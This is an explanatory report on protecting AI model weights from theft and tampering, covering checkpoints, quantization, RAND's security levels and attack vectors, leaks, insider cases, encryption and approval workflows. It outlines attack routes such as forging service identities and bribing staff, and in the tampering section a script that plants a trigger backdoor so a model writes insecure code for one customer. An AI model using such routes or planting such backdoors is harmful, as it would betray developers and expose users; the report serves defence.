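# Controlling who can read AI model weights, and isolating the scripts that process them

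## What are model weights, and which everyday tasks read them?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training. Developers store them in ordinary computer files, and anyone who has the files and knows how the model is built can run it, alter it or pass it on. Some companies publish their weights for anyone to download. Others keep the weights of their strongest models secret, but their staff and software still open the files many times a day to test the model, shrink it, train it further or serve it to customers. Weight access control means deciding who and what may read those files, through which programs, and what code can reach while it handles them.

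A language model turns text into lists of numbers and does arithmetic on them. A typical layer takes a list x and computes Wx + b, where W is a large table of weights and b is a shorter list of learned offsets, which people usually count as weights too. If x and the result each have 10,000 entries, W alone holds 100 million numbers. After many layers, the model produces a score for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the model's prediction errors. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, whose text CounselStack reproduces, defines a weight similarly, as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs.

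The standard reason for guarding this file more closely than the rest, given in a 2024 study of weight security by the research organization RAND, is that a thief who has it can run the model without training it. Reproducing the weights from scratch takes the data, methods and computing power that went into them, and RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the file needs only enough computing power to run the model, plus its architecture, the plan of how the layers fit together. RAND thought a thief might even be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

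### File size and numerical precision

A weight file's size is roughly the number of weights times the bits used to store each one. A model with 500 billion weights at 16 bits (2 bytes) each takes up 1 terabyte (TB). At 4 bits each, the same model takes up 250 gigabytes (GB), which fits on a large USB stick and can be sent over a one-gigabit-per-second network connection in a little over half an hour.

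The step from 16 bits to 4 is called quantization. In a simple version, a script takes a block of neighbouring weights, spaces 16 levels (all that 4 bits can distinguish) evenly across their range, and replaces each weight with the number of its nearest level. The script also stores the scale of each block, so real files are slightly larger than 250 GB. The rounding permanently discards detail, but RAND noted that 4-bit versions perform decently and advised security teams to assume that a thief would take only 4 bits of each weight. Estimates of how long a theft would take should therefore start from 250 GB, whatever the size of the original.

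A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment. It can be far larger than the weights alone because resuming training after a crash also requires the state of the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024), which describes the checkpoint software at the Chinese technology company ByteDance, lists the contents as the weights, a 32-bit copy of them, and two running statistics for each weight (momentum and variance, in the common optimizer Adam). If those statistics also take 32 bits, each weight takes up 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 14 bytes, and the checkpoint of the 500-billion-weight model takes up 7 TB, plus the position in the training data, the step count and a few other items. A thief needs only the weights to run the model.

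### One checkpoint's working week

Suppose that a company is training the 500-billion-weight model and saves a checkpoint on Monday. By Friday seven kinds of job have touched it.

| Day | Job | What opens the file | Every number, or outputs? | What it writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Training | The training program, when it resumes after a crash | Every number, plus the optimizer's state | A new checkpoint at intervals |
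| Tuesday | Conversion | A conversion script | Every number; the model never runs | Another full copy, in a new layout or format |
| Tuesday | Quantization | A quantization script | Every number | A smaller copy that still works |
| Wednesday | Testing | The program that runs the model | Outputs | Answers and scores |
| Thursday | Fine-tuning | A training program | Outputs and gradients, for the researcher | A new, altered checkpoint |
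| Thursday | Interpretability research | An analysis tool | Intermediate values, sometimes the weights | Recorded values, charts, perhaps an edited model |
| Friday | Serving | The company's servers | Outputs | Text for customers |

Any program that runs the model has to load all of its weights into memory. For access control, what matters is how much of that data the program must pass to the person or script using it, and much everyday work requires very little.

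Monday's checkpoint is one of many. Wan and colleagues point out that hardware failures and software bugs are inevitable when training on thousands of chips. Teams therefore keep checkpoints from several points in the run, and each is a complete model that somebody could steal.

Conversion is routine. Training spreads a model over many processors, each of which saves its own slice of the checkpoint, and a job on a different number of machines needs the slices cut differently. ByteDance's engineers used to write a script for each new case. The script downloaded the checkpoint, recut it and uploaded the result, which took about ten minutes on average before an evaluation and half an hour before a restart of training. Each run also left another copy in storage. Over six months, Wan and colleagues counted 1,870 demands for recutting to resume pre-training, 13,080 for moves between training stages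 and 19,844 for evaluation runs, or roughly 190 a day. The platform also trains image and video models, so these numbers do not describe one secret frontier model. ByteCheckpoint instead recuts the slices while the new job loads them. Its developers wanted to save time and processor hours, but the change also leaves fewer scripts and stray copies to secure.

Other conversions change the file format. The widely used toolkit PyTorch saves weights by default in pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, according to *Pickle Scanning*, a guide from Hugging Face, which runs a popular site for sharing models. Loading a pickle file can run code that someone has hidden in it. TensorFlow and Flax, two other toolkits, have their own checkpoint formats. Hugging Face developed another format, safetensors, that holds only numbers and a description of them. The PyTorch Foundation now hosts the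 safetensors project alongside PyTorch, according to SecurityBrief, though the older Hugging Face guide still presents the format as an experiment.

Wednesday's testers send the model questions and mark its answers, so they don't need to read its weights. Even so, evaluation accounted for 57 percent of the recutting of checkpoint files at ByteDance, because each test had to load the checkpoint on a different set of machines.

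Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The researcher supplies the examples and watches the error fall, while the program changes the weights. RAND sketched a way to do this without giving the researcher access to the weights. It uses one function to run the model forward and another to pass gradients, which indicate how to adjust the weights, back through it. Interpretability research, which tries to explain how the numbers inside a model produce its behaviour, is harder to fit into this scheme. A researcher may want to record the intermediate values as a text passes through the layers, or to inspect and edit the weights directly. RAND observed that popular software for interpretability and debugging gives its users full access to the weights.

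On Friday the company makes the model available to customers, who send it text and receive text back. Customers never access the weights file, but serving them requires keeping it on machines with a path to the internet around the clock, so the company cannot keep every copy offline.

RAND concluded that most uses of weights do not require flexible read access to all of them. It relied on interviews with 32 experts and on published literature, and did not count jobs, but the week described above fits its conclusion. Conversion and quantization need every number, and interpretability research sometimes does too. Even for a conversion, though, only the script has to read the file, not the engineer who starts it.

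### Least privilege and the sandbox

The principle of least privilege applies in such situations. Each program and each user should work "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This is one of eight design principles in the first part of Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which reviews how to stop people from reading or changing stored data without permission. The main reason for the principle is to limit the damage from an accident or an error. It also shortens investigations. If a copy of Monday's checkpoint turns up on the internet, the company has to examine every person and program that could read the file, and least privilege keeps that list short.

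The 1975 wording doesn't limit how long permissions last. Current practice adds a time limit, and RAND expects security teams to frequently remove permissions that people no longer need. The wording does cover programs as well as people, which matters because conversion jobs and test runs often use their own accounts (service identities). A model can leak through such an account as completely as through a dishonest employee.

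Under least privilege, Wednesday's testers can send questions but cannot read the file. Tuesday's quantization script is a harder case because it has to read every number. The company can still remove all its other access, including the internet connection, the other checkpoints, and permission to overwrite the original. A sandbox enforces limits of this kind. The *Sandbox* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, describes a controlled environment that restricts potentially malicious software to the system resources it is authorized to use. According to MITRE's *MID-014*, a page in a catalogue of security measures, a program in a sandbox cannot directly call the core of the operating system, read or write files, or use the network. It gets only the filtered access that the sandbox provides.

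### Two directions of harm

What the sandbox has to protect depends on whether the code or the file is suspect.

Tuesday's quantization script may have come from a public website, or an AI agent may have written it overnight without anyone reviewing it. The script could send the secret weights to an outside server or write subtly wrong numbers into the new file, even though the original weights are genuine. Saltzer and Schroeder call the defence against such a leak "confinement", which means letting a borrowed program use data without being able to release them. Confinement is awkward for a quantization script because its legitimate output, a 250 GB working model, is itself the secret. The output needs storage as well guarded as the original's, because blocking the network achieves little if the sandbox saves the result in a folder open to the whole company.

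A company's own script may also load a stranger's file, as when a researcher downloads a public model for comparison and opens it with code the company has used for years. PyTorch's *Security Policy* warns that "Pytorch models are programs" and that running an untrusted one is equivalent to running untrusted code. The weights don't need to be kept secret in this case, but the machine is at risk, along with the credentials on it (the passwords and keys that open other systems). PyTorch recommends using a sandbox and preferring the safetensors format. The version 2.6 copy of the policy also described a restricted loading mode as secure "to our knowledge", which is no longer safe advice. OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) describes a flaw in that mode through which a crafted checkpoint can corrupt memory and potentially run an attacker's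 code.

If the researcher's machine can also read Monday's checkpoint, code hidden in the downloaded file is an untrusted script that may be able to read secret weights. Services that convert other people's models are especially exposed, because they must open strangers' files in the old, unsafe format to write them in the safe one. In February 2024 The Hacker News reported that researchers had found a way to compromise Hugging Face's safetensors conversion service, which exposed models to supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with something the victims already trust.

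Both directions involve two separate kinds of damage, which Saltzer and Schroeder called unauthorized release and unauthorized modification. Security engineers now speak of secrecy and integrity. Saltzer and Schroeder also noted in 1975 that an intruder can change information without seeing it, so an account that can write to a checkpoint but not read it is still dangerous. According to the National Law Review's summary, California's law covers the cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased weights from unauthorized modification or transfer.

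Once a developer has released a model's weights, they no longer need to be kept secret. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a public model, which is plainly right as far as theft goes. But RAND's study did not cover integrity, and people who download a public model still need the file that the developer published, because an altered copy may behave differently or carry code. They can check this by comparing checksums, which are short numbers computed from the whole file. In practice, any change to the file changes its checksum. Hugging Face also lets uploaders sign their files, but warns that a signature guarantees where a file came from, not that it is safe.

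The same care applies to secret weights inside a company. Wednesday's test results apply to the model customers use on Friday only if nobody has altered it in between, and a matching checksum can confirm that the file is unchanged. A checksum of the original can't be used to verify a quantized copy, because the conversion is expected to change the checksum. If customers will use that copy, the company has to test it and record a new checksum for it.

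## Who might copy or alter the weights, and what has happened so far?

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that an adversary who stole a developer's weights could wipe out years of technological advantage. A thief could also try to train away a deployed model's safeguards, since many of them are part of its weights.

Attackers' capabilities are harder to establish. In 2024, RAND interviewed 32 people who work on the question and pooled their judgments. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. The others were six government national security specialists, six security experts from industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organizations, and two specialists in insider threats.

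### Thirty-eight ways in

RAND compiled 38 attack vectors from the interviews and published sources. These are methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights or get the weights out. RAND included a method if it found evidence that the method had worked in a real attack on a digital system, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several of them vouched for real cases that had never become public. The counts below come from RAND's list.

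| Category | Vectors | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Exploiting a known flaw in software that the company hasn't updated |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Using a weakness that someone deliberately built into a login product |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding an extra, less secure copy of the weights |
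| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Training an imitation on the model's answers |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdropping, or reading signals that hardware gives off |
| Unauthorized physical access | 7 | Planting a portable device in the building |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Going through a vendor that holds sensitive information |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee, or getting an agent hired |

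Strong protection in one category does not make up for a weakness in another. A company with excellent passwords and guarded data centres can still have its model stolen because a conversion script left a copy in an ordinary storage folder.

RAND then asked its experts to score, from 1 to 5, how likely each method was to succeed in a single operation against an average technology company with only basic protection. They scored each method separately for five classes of attacker. Success meant getting closer to the weights, and stealing them might take several such steps. The results are rough averages of opinion. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and RAND discarded claims that known attacks contradicted. The experts agreed more about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers than about spying, break-ins and the most capable states, so the scores are least certain for the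 attackers developers have most reason to fear.

### Five classes of attacker, five security levels

Each class has all the abilities of the ones below it, and each security level is the protection needed to stop the matching class.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | No number set |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | No number set |
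| SL3 | Criminal hacking groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, and insiders | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the world's most capable states | 8 |

The top two levels differ in how much effort a state puts into one target. Leading states can run more than 100 SL4-type operations a year, but only a handful of operations get the highest priority. RAND defines that highest class as comparable to 1,000 experts working for years on one operation, with a budget of up to $1 billion.

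RAND used the scores to help decide which protections belong at which level. It generally placed a defence at the lowest level whose attackers had a realistic chance (a score above 1) of using the method it blocks. Eight of the 38 methods were realistic only for the two strongest classes of attacker, so a company would need to defend against them only if it was aiming above SL3, for example because it was worried about foreign intelligence services.

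RAND defines the higher security levels more cautiously. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system is one that someone could plausibly claim would thwart its attackers. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Some of its experts thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Because the experts disagreed so widely, the upper levels are best read as engineering targets rather than measured probabilities that the weights are safe.

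### Why insiders appear only at SL3

SL2's threat model excludes insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A company could therefore fully meet SL2 and still have its weights stolen by a disgruntled engineer with a valid login.

RAND put insiders in the same class as criminal hacking groups because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, though the measures overlap only in part. The placement at SL3 reflects the cost of defence and does not predict that only sophisticated attackers will have inside help. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the RAND framework from weights to research know-how. Its participants rated threats involving people, and weaknesses in staffing and procedure, as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker. That rating does not apply directly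 to weights, because an employee can give away a research idea in casual conversation, but not the weights.

Defending against insiders also helps against outsiders, because a computer applies the same limits to an account whoever is using it. Suppose a criminal group tricks one of Wednesday's testers into revealing her login, so that it can do whatever her account can do. If the account can download the checkpoint, the group can take the model. If the account can only send questions and receive answers, the group has to find another route, which takes time and gives the company more chances to notice. The restriction works equally well if the tester herself is dishonest.

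RAND calls it critical here to cut the number of people with access to the weights and to make the interfaces to them resistant to copying. Other measures against insiders help less against outside attackers. Testing employees' honesty, which RAND adds at SL4, doesn't protect against a stolen password, and limits on accounts don't stop an attacker who exploits a software flaw to bypass the access system.

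### Two models that leaked

There are two publicly known cases of model weights getting out. In 2024 RAND counted one definite and one debatable leak of a leading model, citing press reports about Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral.

Meta had been giving LLaMA's weights to researchers who applied for them. In March 2023, somebody posted the files online, where anyone could download them. In January 2024, Mistral's chief executive confirmed that one of his company's models had leaked too. He blamed an employee of a customer with early access, and described the leaked file as a quantized copy of an older model. As far as is publicly known, neither leak required breaking into the company's own systems.

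In the second *International AI Safety Report*, a review by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, although they noted reports of other security breaches. This is consistent with the Meta and Mistral leaks if "theft" means taking weights that a developer was keeping to itself. Both companies had already given copies to selected outsiders, and the leaks spread those copies further than the companies had agreed to. If theft includes all unauthorized copying, the LLaMA leak would count.

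A developer that gives other organizations a copy of its model weights depends on the security of every recipient and the honesty of every recipient's staff. RAND's study includes this arrangement, listing on-premises deployment, where a separate organization runs the model on its own machines, among the five environments in which models need protection.

### The insider cases

Courts and prosecutors have dealt with several employees of AI and chip developers. None of these cases has established a theft of weights.

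In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, according to The Hacker News' *Ex-Google Engineer Convicted for Stealing AI Secrets for China Startup* (2026). He had taken more than 2,000 confidential documents. They were about the chips and infrastructure Google uses for AI, not model weights.

His method is still relevant because an engineer with raw read access to a checkpoint would also start with legitimate access to the material. ABC News' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets*, published when prosecutors first charged him in March 2024, summarizes the indictment. Ding had access to confidential information about Google's supercomputing data centres, and he began uploading hundreds of files to a personal cloud account about two years before the charges. Within weeks,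 prosecutors said, a Chinese start-up offered him the job of chief technology officer. Google said that it had strict safeguards and had found the theft through its own investigation, but Ding moved a large amount of material out before anyone stopped him.

Other cases are only accusations. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had taken trade secrets connected with its Grok chatbot before leaving to join OpenAI. The suit does not prove that he took anything, including weights. In February 2026 prosecutors charged two former Google engineers and the husband of one of them with stealing trade secrets. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets* (2026) reports that the alleged secrets concerned the Tensor chip in Google's Pixel phones, not the weights of a frontier model.

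The most recent accusation involves OpenAI. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found a recorder on or about 30 September in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into a USB port on the back of a television, apparently two days earlier. Its contents were encrypted. Cameras had recorded an engineer, employed at OpenAI since July 2025, near the room on several dates, although he was not authorized to attend meetings there. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and he is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations.

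AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* adds that the criminal complaint does not explain what he might have wanted to do with any recordings. OpenAI told AP that it had "no indications" so far that he had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. This is useful but inconclusive evidence, because it is a company's early statement about its own security during an open investigation. Prosecutors alleged in a later filing that he had Saudi government support, as Kanchwala (2026) reported in *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Office Allegedly Had Saudi Backing*. No court has yet ruled on any of this.

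If the allegations are true, the target was people's conversations. A microphone can record someone explaining a training method in two minutes, but it can't copy a 250 GB file. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that this makes know-how much harder to contain than weights. A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, while ideas are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. These ideas are also valuable. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power that language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance.

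Insiders may therefore have taken documents because documents were easier to reach. It's also possible that controls on weights have worked, or that someone has taken weights without being caught. We can't tell from these cases which explanation is right.

### Theft, detection and disclosure

The public learns of a theft only if the victim notices it and someone discloses it. Copying leaves the original file in place, so nothing goes missing. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks became known because someone posted the files for others to use. A government that wanted to run a stolen model secretly, or study how it was made, would have good reason not to post it.

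Several weight thefts could happen without the public hearing of any. Suppose, for illustration, that developers notice one theft in three, and that one in three of those becomes public. Each theft then has a one in nine chance of becoming public. After five thefts, the chance that the public has heard of none is (8/9) to the fifth power, or about 55 percent. Nobody knows the true fractions, but if they are close to these, the lack of any publicly known theft would be weak evidence that none had happened.

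RAND gives reasons to expect that only a small fraction of attacks by the strongest attackers become known. Most well-resourced, long-running hacking operations go on for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders cannot check that testimony, and it covers attacks on all kinds of targets, but it suggests that counting known incidents will understate what capable states do.

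Victims also have reasons to keep quiet, including embarrassment, commercial harm and an ongoing investigation. Even in the hidden recorder case, AP noted that the complaint did not name the company, which identified itself in a separate statement.

The absence of known thefts is stronger evidence against theft by attackers who would publish or openly sell the weights, since the public would probably hear of it. It is weak evidence against theft by a state service that would keep its copy secret. Bengio and colleagues' finding covers events only up to December 2025. The later cases described here add a conviction and two sets of charges, but none of them establishes a theft of weights.

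### Altering the weights

An attacker may want to change a model instead of copying it. For example, Tuesday's quantization script could adjust a small share of the weights so that the model passes Wednesday's tests but writes insecure code when a particular customer's name appears. The attacker needs permission to write to the file, or control of a program that has it, but doesn't need to move 250 GB out of the building, so the attack would not trigger alarms or limits on outgoing data.

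RAND's levels are a poor guide to this danger because its 2024 study dealt only with theft. The study's list of 38 methods deliberately omits poisoned training data, meaning examples planted to teach a model behaviour its developer never intended. SL3 calls for frequently comparing systems with a clean reference configuration, but this checks the machines, not the weights in the checkpoint. A company that reaches SL3 or SL4 may also have made tampering harder, since theft and tampering involve many of the same accounts and programs, but the level doesn't measure how much harder. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, a design for SL5 facilities that run trained models, aims to protect the integrity of weights as well as their secrecy.

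None of the cases above involved altered weights, but that absence is even harder to interpret than the absence of theft. An altered model stays in place and answers most questions normally, so it may be harder to notice than a stolen copy, which may eventually turn up somewhere it shouldn't be. A checksum cannot detect tampering that happened during training or conversion, before anyone recorded the checksum.

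## Who should be able to read the weight files?

Theft and tampering both start with an account that can reach the weight file. An access system controls which accounts can reach it, what each may do with it, and for how long. Most of the system's parts are ordinary security tools, but they have to cover every copy of the weights because stealing any one copy is enough.

### Finding the copies and moving them into a few stores

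The company needs an inventory of all its copies of the weights before it can protect them. By Friday, it has a recut version of Monday's checkpoint for the test machines, a 250 GB quantized version, a fine-tuned version, the copies on the serving machines and probably a backup. The inventory should give each copy's location and checksum, the checkpoint it came from, the person responsible for it and its deletion date. A RAND table of security controls for model weights includes a central inventory, but only of production models, meaning those in service. That is too narrow, because a checkpoint from late in training may be nearly as capable as the finished model.

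In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker said that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though the practice will probably fade. From SL2 upwards, RAND's 2024 study requires companies to keep weights on servers and either block unauthorized copies or regularly search their networks for them. A search for known checksums will miss a quantized copy, so the search also has to cover any large file that resembles weights.

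SL3 goes further by limiting the weights to a small number of centrally managed stores. Training, research and serving may each have a copy, but researchers can't make their own copies. RAND (2024) listed centralizing the copies first among the priorities it announced with the study, which describes this step as a prerequisite for many other controls. None of the priorities was in wide use at the time, but RAND thought companies could achieve all of them within a year.

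A company can also plant a fake copy of the weights on a poorly protected server that no employee has permission to use. Anyone who opens the copy sets off an alarm. RAND includes such decoys at SL3 but reports that many experts consider them ineffective.

### Encryption and the key service

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the key, a secret number, can restore it. This helps only if the key is somewhere else. In a common arrangement there are two keys:

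1. The store creates a data key and encrypts the checkpoint with it.
2. A separate key management service encrypts the data key with a master key, which never leaves the service. The store keeps the encrypted data key beside the checkpoint and erases the plain one.
3. When a job needs the weights, it sends the encrypted data key to the service and proves its identity. The service checks the job's permissions, records the request and returns the plain data key.
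4. The job decrypts the weights in its own memory.

An administrator of the store can now copy the file but gets only encrypted data, while an administrator of the key service controls the keys but has no access to the file. Stealing the model takes both kinds of access, which neither administrator has as long as the company gives the two jobs to different people.

Keys need even closer guarding than weights in one respect, because they are so small. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes, which someone could copy onto a scrap of paper. A cap on outgoing data that would delay the theft of a 250 GB file for months would not stop the theft of a key, and a thief who already has an encrypted backup needs only the key to read it. RAND calls for a key management system at SL2. At SL3, it also calls for keeping less-secure software off the machines that hold keys.

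Encryption does not protect the weights from a job that has permission to decrypt them. A quantization script, for example, reads every weight unencrypted, however secure the key service is.

### Roles and service identities

Companies usually attach permissions to roles and then assign people to the roles. At SL1, RAND expects only a few broad roles, such as engineering, human resources and IT. These are too broad for controlling access to weights, because "engineering" may cover most of an AI company.

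Programs need roles as well, so each kind of job should have its own service identity. If training, conversion and serving all shared one account, an attacker who broke into a customer-facing server could read every checkpoint the company had. A separate serving account can read only the version that customers use.

The table below shows how a company might divide the rights. "Read" means reading the decrypted file, and "run" means sending the model inputs and receiving its outputs.

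| Role or account | Read | Run | Copy | Delete | Approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Engineer | No | Yes | No | No | A colleague's job |
| Training service | Its own run's checkpoints | Yes | Only saves new checkpoints | No | No |
| Conversion service | One named checkpoint, during the job | No | One converted copy | No | No |
| Serving service | The released version | Yes | No | No | No |
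| Store administrator | No | No | Encrypted copies only | With a second approval | No |
| Key administrator | No | No | No | No, but see below | No |
| Security officer | No | No | No | No | Copies, deletions and changes to access rules |
| AI coding agent | No | If its task needs it | No | No | No |

None of the people listed in the table can read the weight file. For interpretability research that requires the weight values themselves, a company can provide restricted interfaces or an isolated room.

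The table includes a delete column because an attacker might try to sabotage the files. A hijacked training service that can only add checkpoints can't destroy the earlier ones. The key administrator has no delete right over the files, but destroying a master key makes every copy that depends on it unreadable, so that action needs a second approval too.

People can log in by touching a hardware security key, but a program running at night has no one there to do this, so its service identity needs a credential that the program can present by itself. Developers often paste such credentials into code. RAND cites a finding that 5.5 of every 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) on the code-sharing site GitHub contained unprotected secrets such as passwords and keys. Giving each job a new credential that expires when the job ends is safer, because a credential that leaks later won't work.

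### One request, from purpose to expiry

On Tuesday at 10:00, an engineer requests access to Monday's checkpoint to make a 4-bit version. Her request identifies the checkpoint by its checksum and gives the exact version of the quantization script, the store that will receive the result, and the purpose, which is a speed test for the serving team. She asks for two hours of access, which is plenty because the script needs about 17 minutes to read 1 TB at one gigabyte per second.

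A colleague has to approve the request after checking that the serving team asked for this version, that someone has reviewed the script, and that the destination is one of the guarded stores. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) calls this pattern "two-party control". Under it, no one has persistent access to production-critical environments, and anyone who needs access must ask a coworker for time-limited access and give a business justification. Anthropic recommended the practice for every system used to develop, train, host or deploy frontier models, and argued that even new AI developers without large resources could adopt it. Anthropic was still implementing it in 2023.

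One colleague's approval may not be enough for a job that creates another complete model. For intentional copies of the full weights, RAND's SL3 requires several approvers, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. It makes sense to apply that rule to quantized copies too, because they are also working models. One approval can cover a fixed number of copies, so the executive doesn't have to read a form for every conversion.

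The access system then gives permission to the conversion service, not to the engineer. The service starts the approved script on a clean machine, obtains the data key and reads the checkpoint. It writes the result to the guarded store, and the new copy is recorded in the inventory with its own checksum.

The log now holds the names of the engineer and her colleague, the script version, the key request and the amount of data read and written. These entries should be consistent. A quantization of this model should read about 1 TB and write a little over 250 GB. If the log shows 500 GB of output, the script may have written the quantized model twice, and someone should find out where the second copy went.

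The permission expires at noon. After that, the service can't fetch the key again, but any weights already in a machine's memory remain there. The system also has to stop the job and wipe the machine's temporary storage.

Suppose an engineer needs to run weight-reading jobs for two hours a week. With standing access, the engineer's account could start such a job at any of the week's 168 hours. Expiring access cuts that to two hours, a factor of 84. The risk falls by less than that, because someone who has stolen the engineer's login can also request access. Much then depends on whether the approver reads the request. Colleagues are fairly well placed to notice trouble. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report which found that, in almost 40 percent of cases where courts convicted employees of taking data, people had seen worrying behaviour before the arrest. An approver who routinely approves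 forty requests a day will notice much less.

### Records that nobody can edit, and rights that nobody uses

A thief with administrator rights will try to erase the evidence. RAND recommends recording every sensitive interaction in a log that accepts new entries but no edits, starting at Security Level 2 (SL2). The people who run the weight store should not also run the log.

A company can make tampering with the log visible by chaining the entries together. Each entry carries a checksum computed from its own text and the previous entry's checksum:

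cₙ = H(entryₙ, cₙ₋₁)

Here H is the function that computes the checksum. Changing entry 50 changes c₅₀ and every later checksum. An intruder could recompute them all, so the company regularly saves the latest checksum in a separate place and compares the log against it. This lets the company detect a change but doesn't prevent one. RAND recommends hardware protection for the logs at SL4.

Somebody also has to review the records. SL3 combines automatic alerts about unusual traffic with human review of a sample of interactions. RAND wants employees to know about this monitoring because that may deter some of them.

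A company can also use the logs to find access rights that nobody needs. People change teams and keep their old roles. A team abandons a conversion pipeline, but the pipeline's service identity can still read checkpoints. Time limits don't solve this, because the right to request access can remain after the job that required it has ended. A company might compare the list of roles with the log every three months and remove any that nobody has used. For this purpose, RAND asks security teams to track the rights of devices, services and processes as well as those of people.

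### Ways round the system

Experts told RAND that even companies with several layers of access control often give certain people "break glass" access, which bypasses those controls in an emergency or for administrative or legal reasons. These people may work in IT operations, the legal department or law enforcement, and they can reach sensitive material, sometimes including all the encryption keys. RAND was particularly concerned about this kind of access because it avoids so many defences at once, and because some of the people who hold it know little about technology and are easier to trick.

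Companies need an emergency account for reading the weights when the key service fails. That account can still require two people, alert the security team as soon as anyone uses it, and expire after an hour. At SL5, RAND is much stricter and forbids any alternative way to recover keys. A company that loses its key would then lose the weights too, a risk few companies would accept for their only copy of a model.

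Administrators and key holders are obvious targets. RAND recounts how attackers broke into the password manager company LastPass by exploiting old software on an employee's home computer, recording what the employee typed, and using the password to reach sensitive company material. In the Storm-0558 attack on Microsoft's Outlook, attackers obtained a single cryptographic key, used it to forge proofs of identity, and got into accounts at dozens of organizations. The same could happen to a weight store. If an attacker can forge the conversion service's identity, the key service will answer requests from the attacker's machine, and the log will show only valid logins.

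The system that issues identities is therefore as sensitive as the weights, and so is permission to reset a password or add an account to a role.

Backups protect against loss and sabotage, but they also give a thief another copy of the weights to steal. RAND recommends regular backups in its table of controls, but it seems wrong to list theft among the threats they mitigate. Backups of weights belong in the inventory, under different keys from the originals but the same approval rules. So do crash dumps, the copies of a program's memory that some systems save for debugging when the program fails. A dump from a machine that was running the model may contain all of its weights.

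The last group is people who can edit the code that enforces the rules. An engineer with no right to read any checkpoint may be able to change "two hours" to "two thousand hours" in a settings file, or add herself to the list of approvers. RAND counts this code and these settings as sensitive from SL2. At SL3, at least two people must approve an update, and a security review may delay it further. RAND calls it critical to close off ways around this rule, such as a "force submit" button that skips approval, or a way to open the files directly without the usual tools. The rule must also cover the approval software and the list of approvers, because otherwise one person could turn the rule off.

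Two administrators who collude can still get through. So can one administrator who deceives a careless colleague.

### What RAND asks for at SL1, SL2 and SL3

RAND's 2024 study spreads these measures over its first three levels.

| | SL1 | SL2 | SL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Mainly cloud data centres | Servers only, never laptops | A few central stores on dedicated machines |
| Encryption | At least 128-bit | At least 256-bit, with a key management system | As SL2, with keys on dedicated machines |
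| Who has access | Relevant groups of employees | Relevant employees, including the whole development team concerned | Capped numbers of people with a concrete need, none of them permanently |
| Login | Password plus a text message or app | Hardware security key | As SL2 |
| Records | Which account had access, and when | Every sensitive interaction, with no edits | As SL2, plus alerts and sampling by people |
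| New copies | Staff trusted to keep data inside the company | Blocked, or found by regular searches | Approval by several people, including an executive |
| Changes to sensitive code | No specific rule | Recorded | Approval by two people and a security review |

The largest change comes between SL2 and SL3. An SL2 company knows where its weights are and who has used them, but an entire development team can still have access all year. At SL3, even authorized users cannot read the weights directly, except in a physically isolated setting.

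RAND's experts largely agreed about the first two security levels, but some wanted SL3 to require slightly more and others slightly less. RAND presented all of the levels as a guide for security teams rather than a standard that a company could pass or fail.

RAND's later report, *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026), proposes a standardized framework of 262 controls against organized cybercrime and insiders. The controls address 31 attack methods that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND adapted the controls from NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a general catalogue of security and privacy controls that US federal agencies use. Its access control family includes account management, separation of duties and least privilege, so many security teams and auditors already know the vocabulary.

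RAND designed the framework with the aim of letting a company introduce it step by step within six to 12 months. A company whose researchers all read checkpoints directly would presumably need longer than one that already runs its jobs through service identities.

### How many people?

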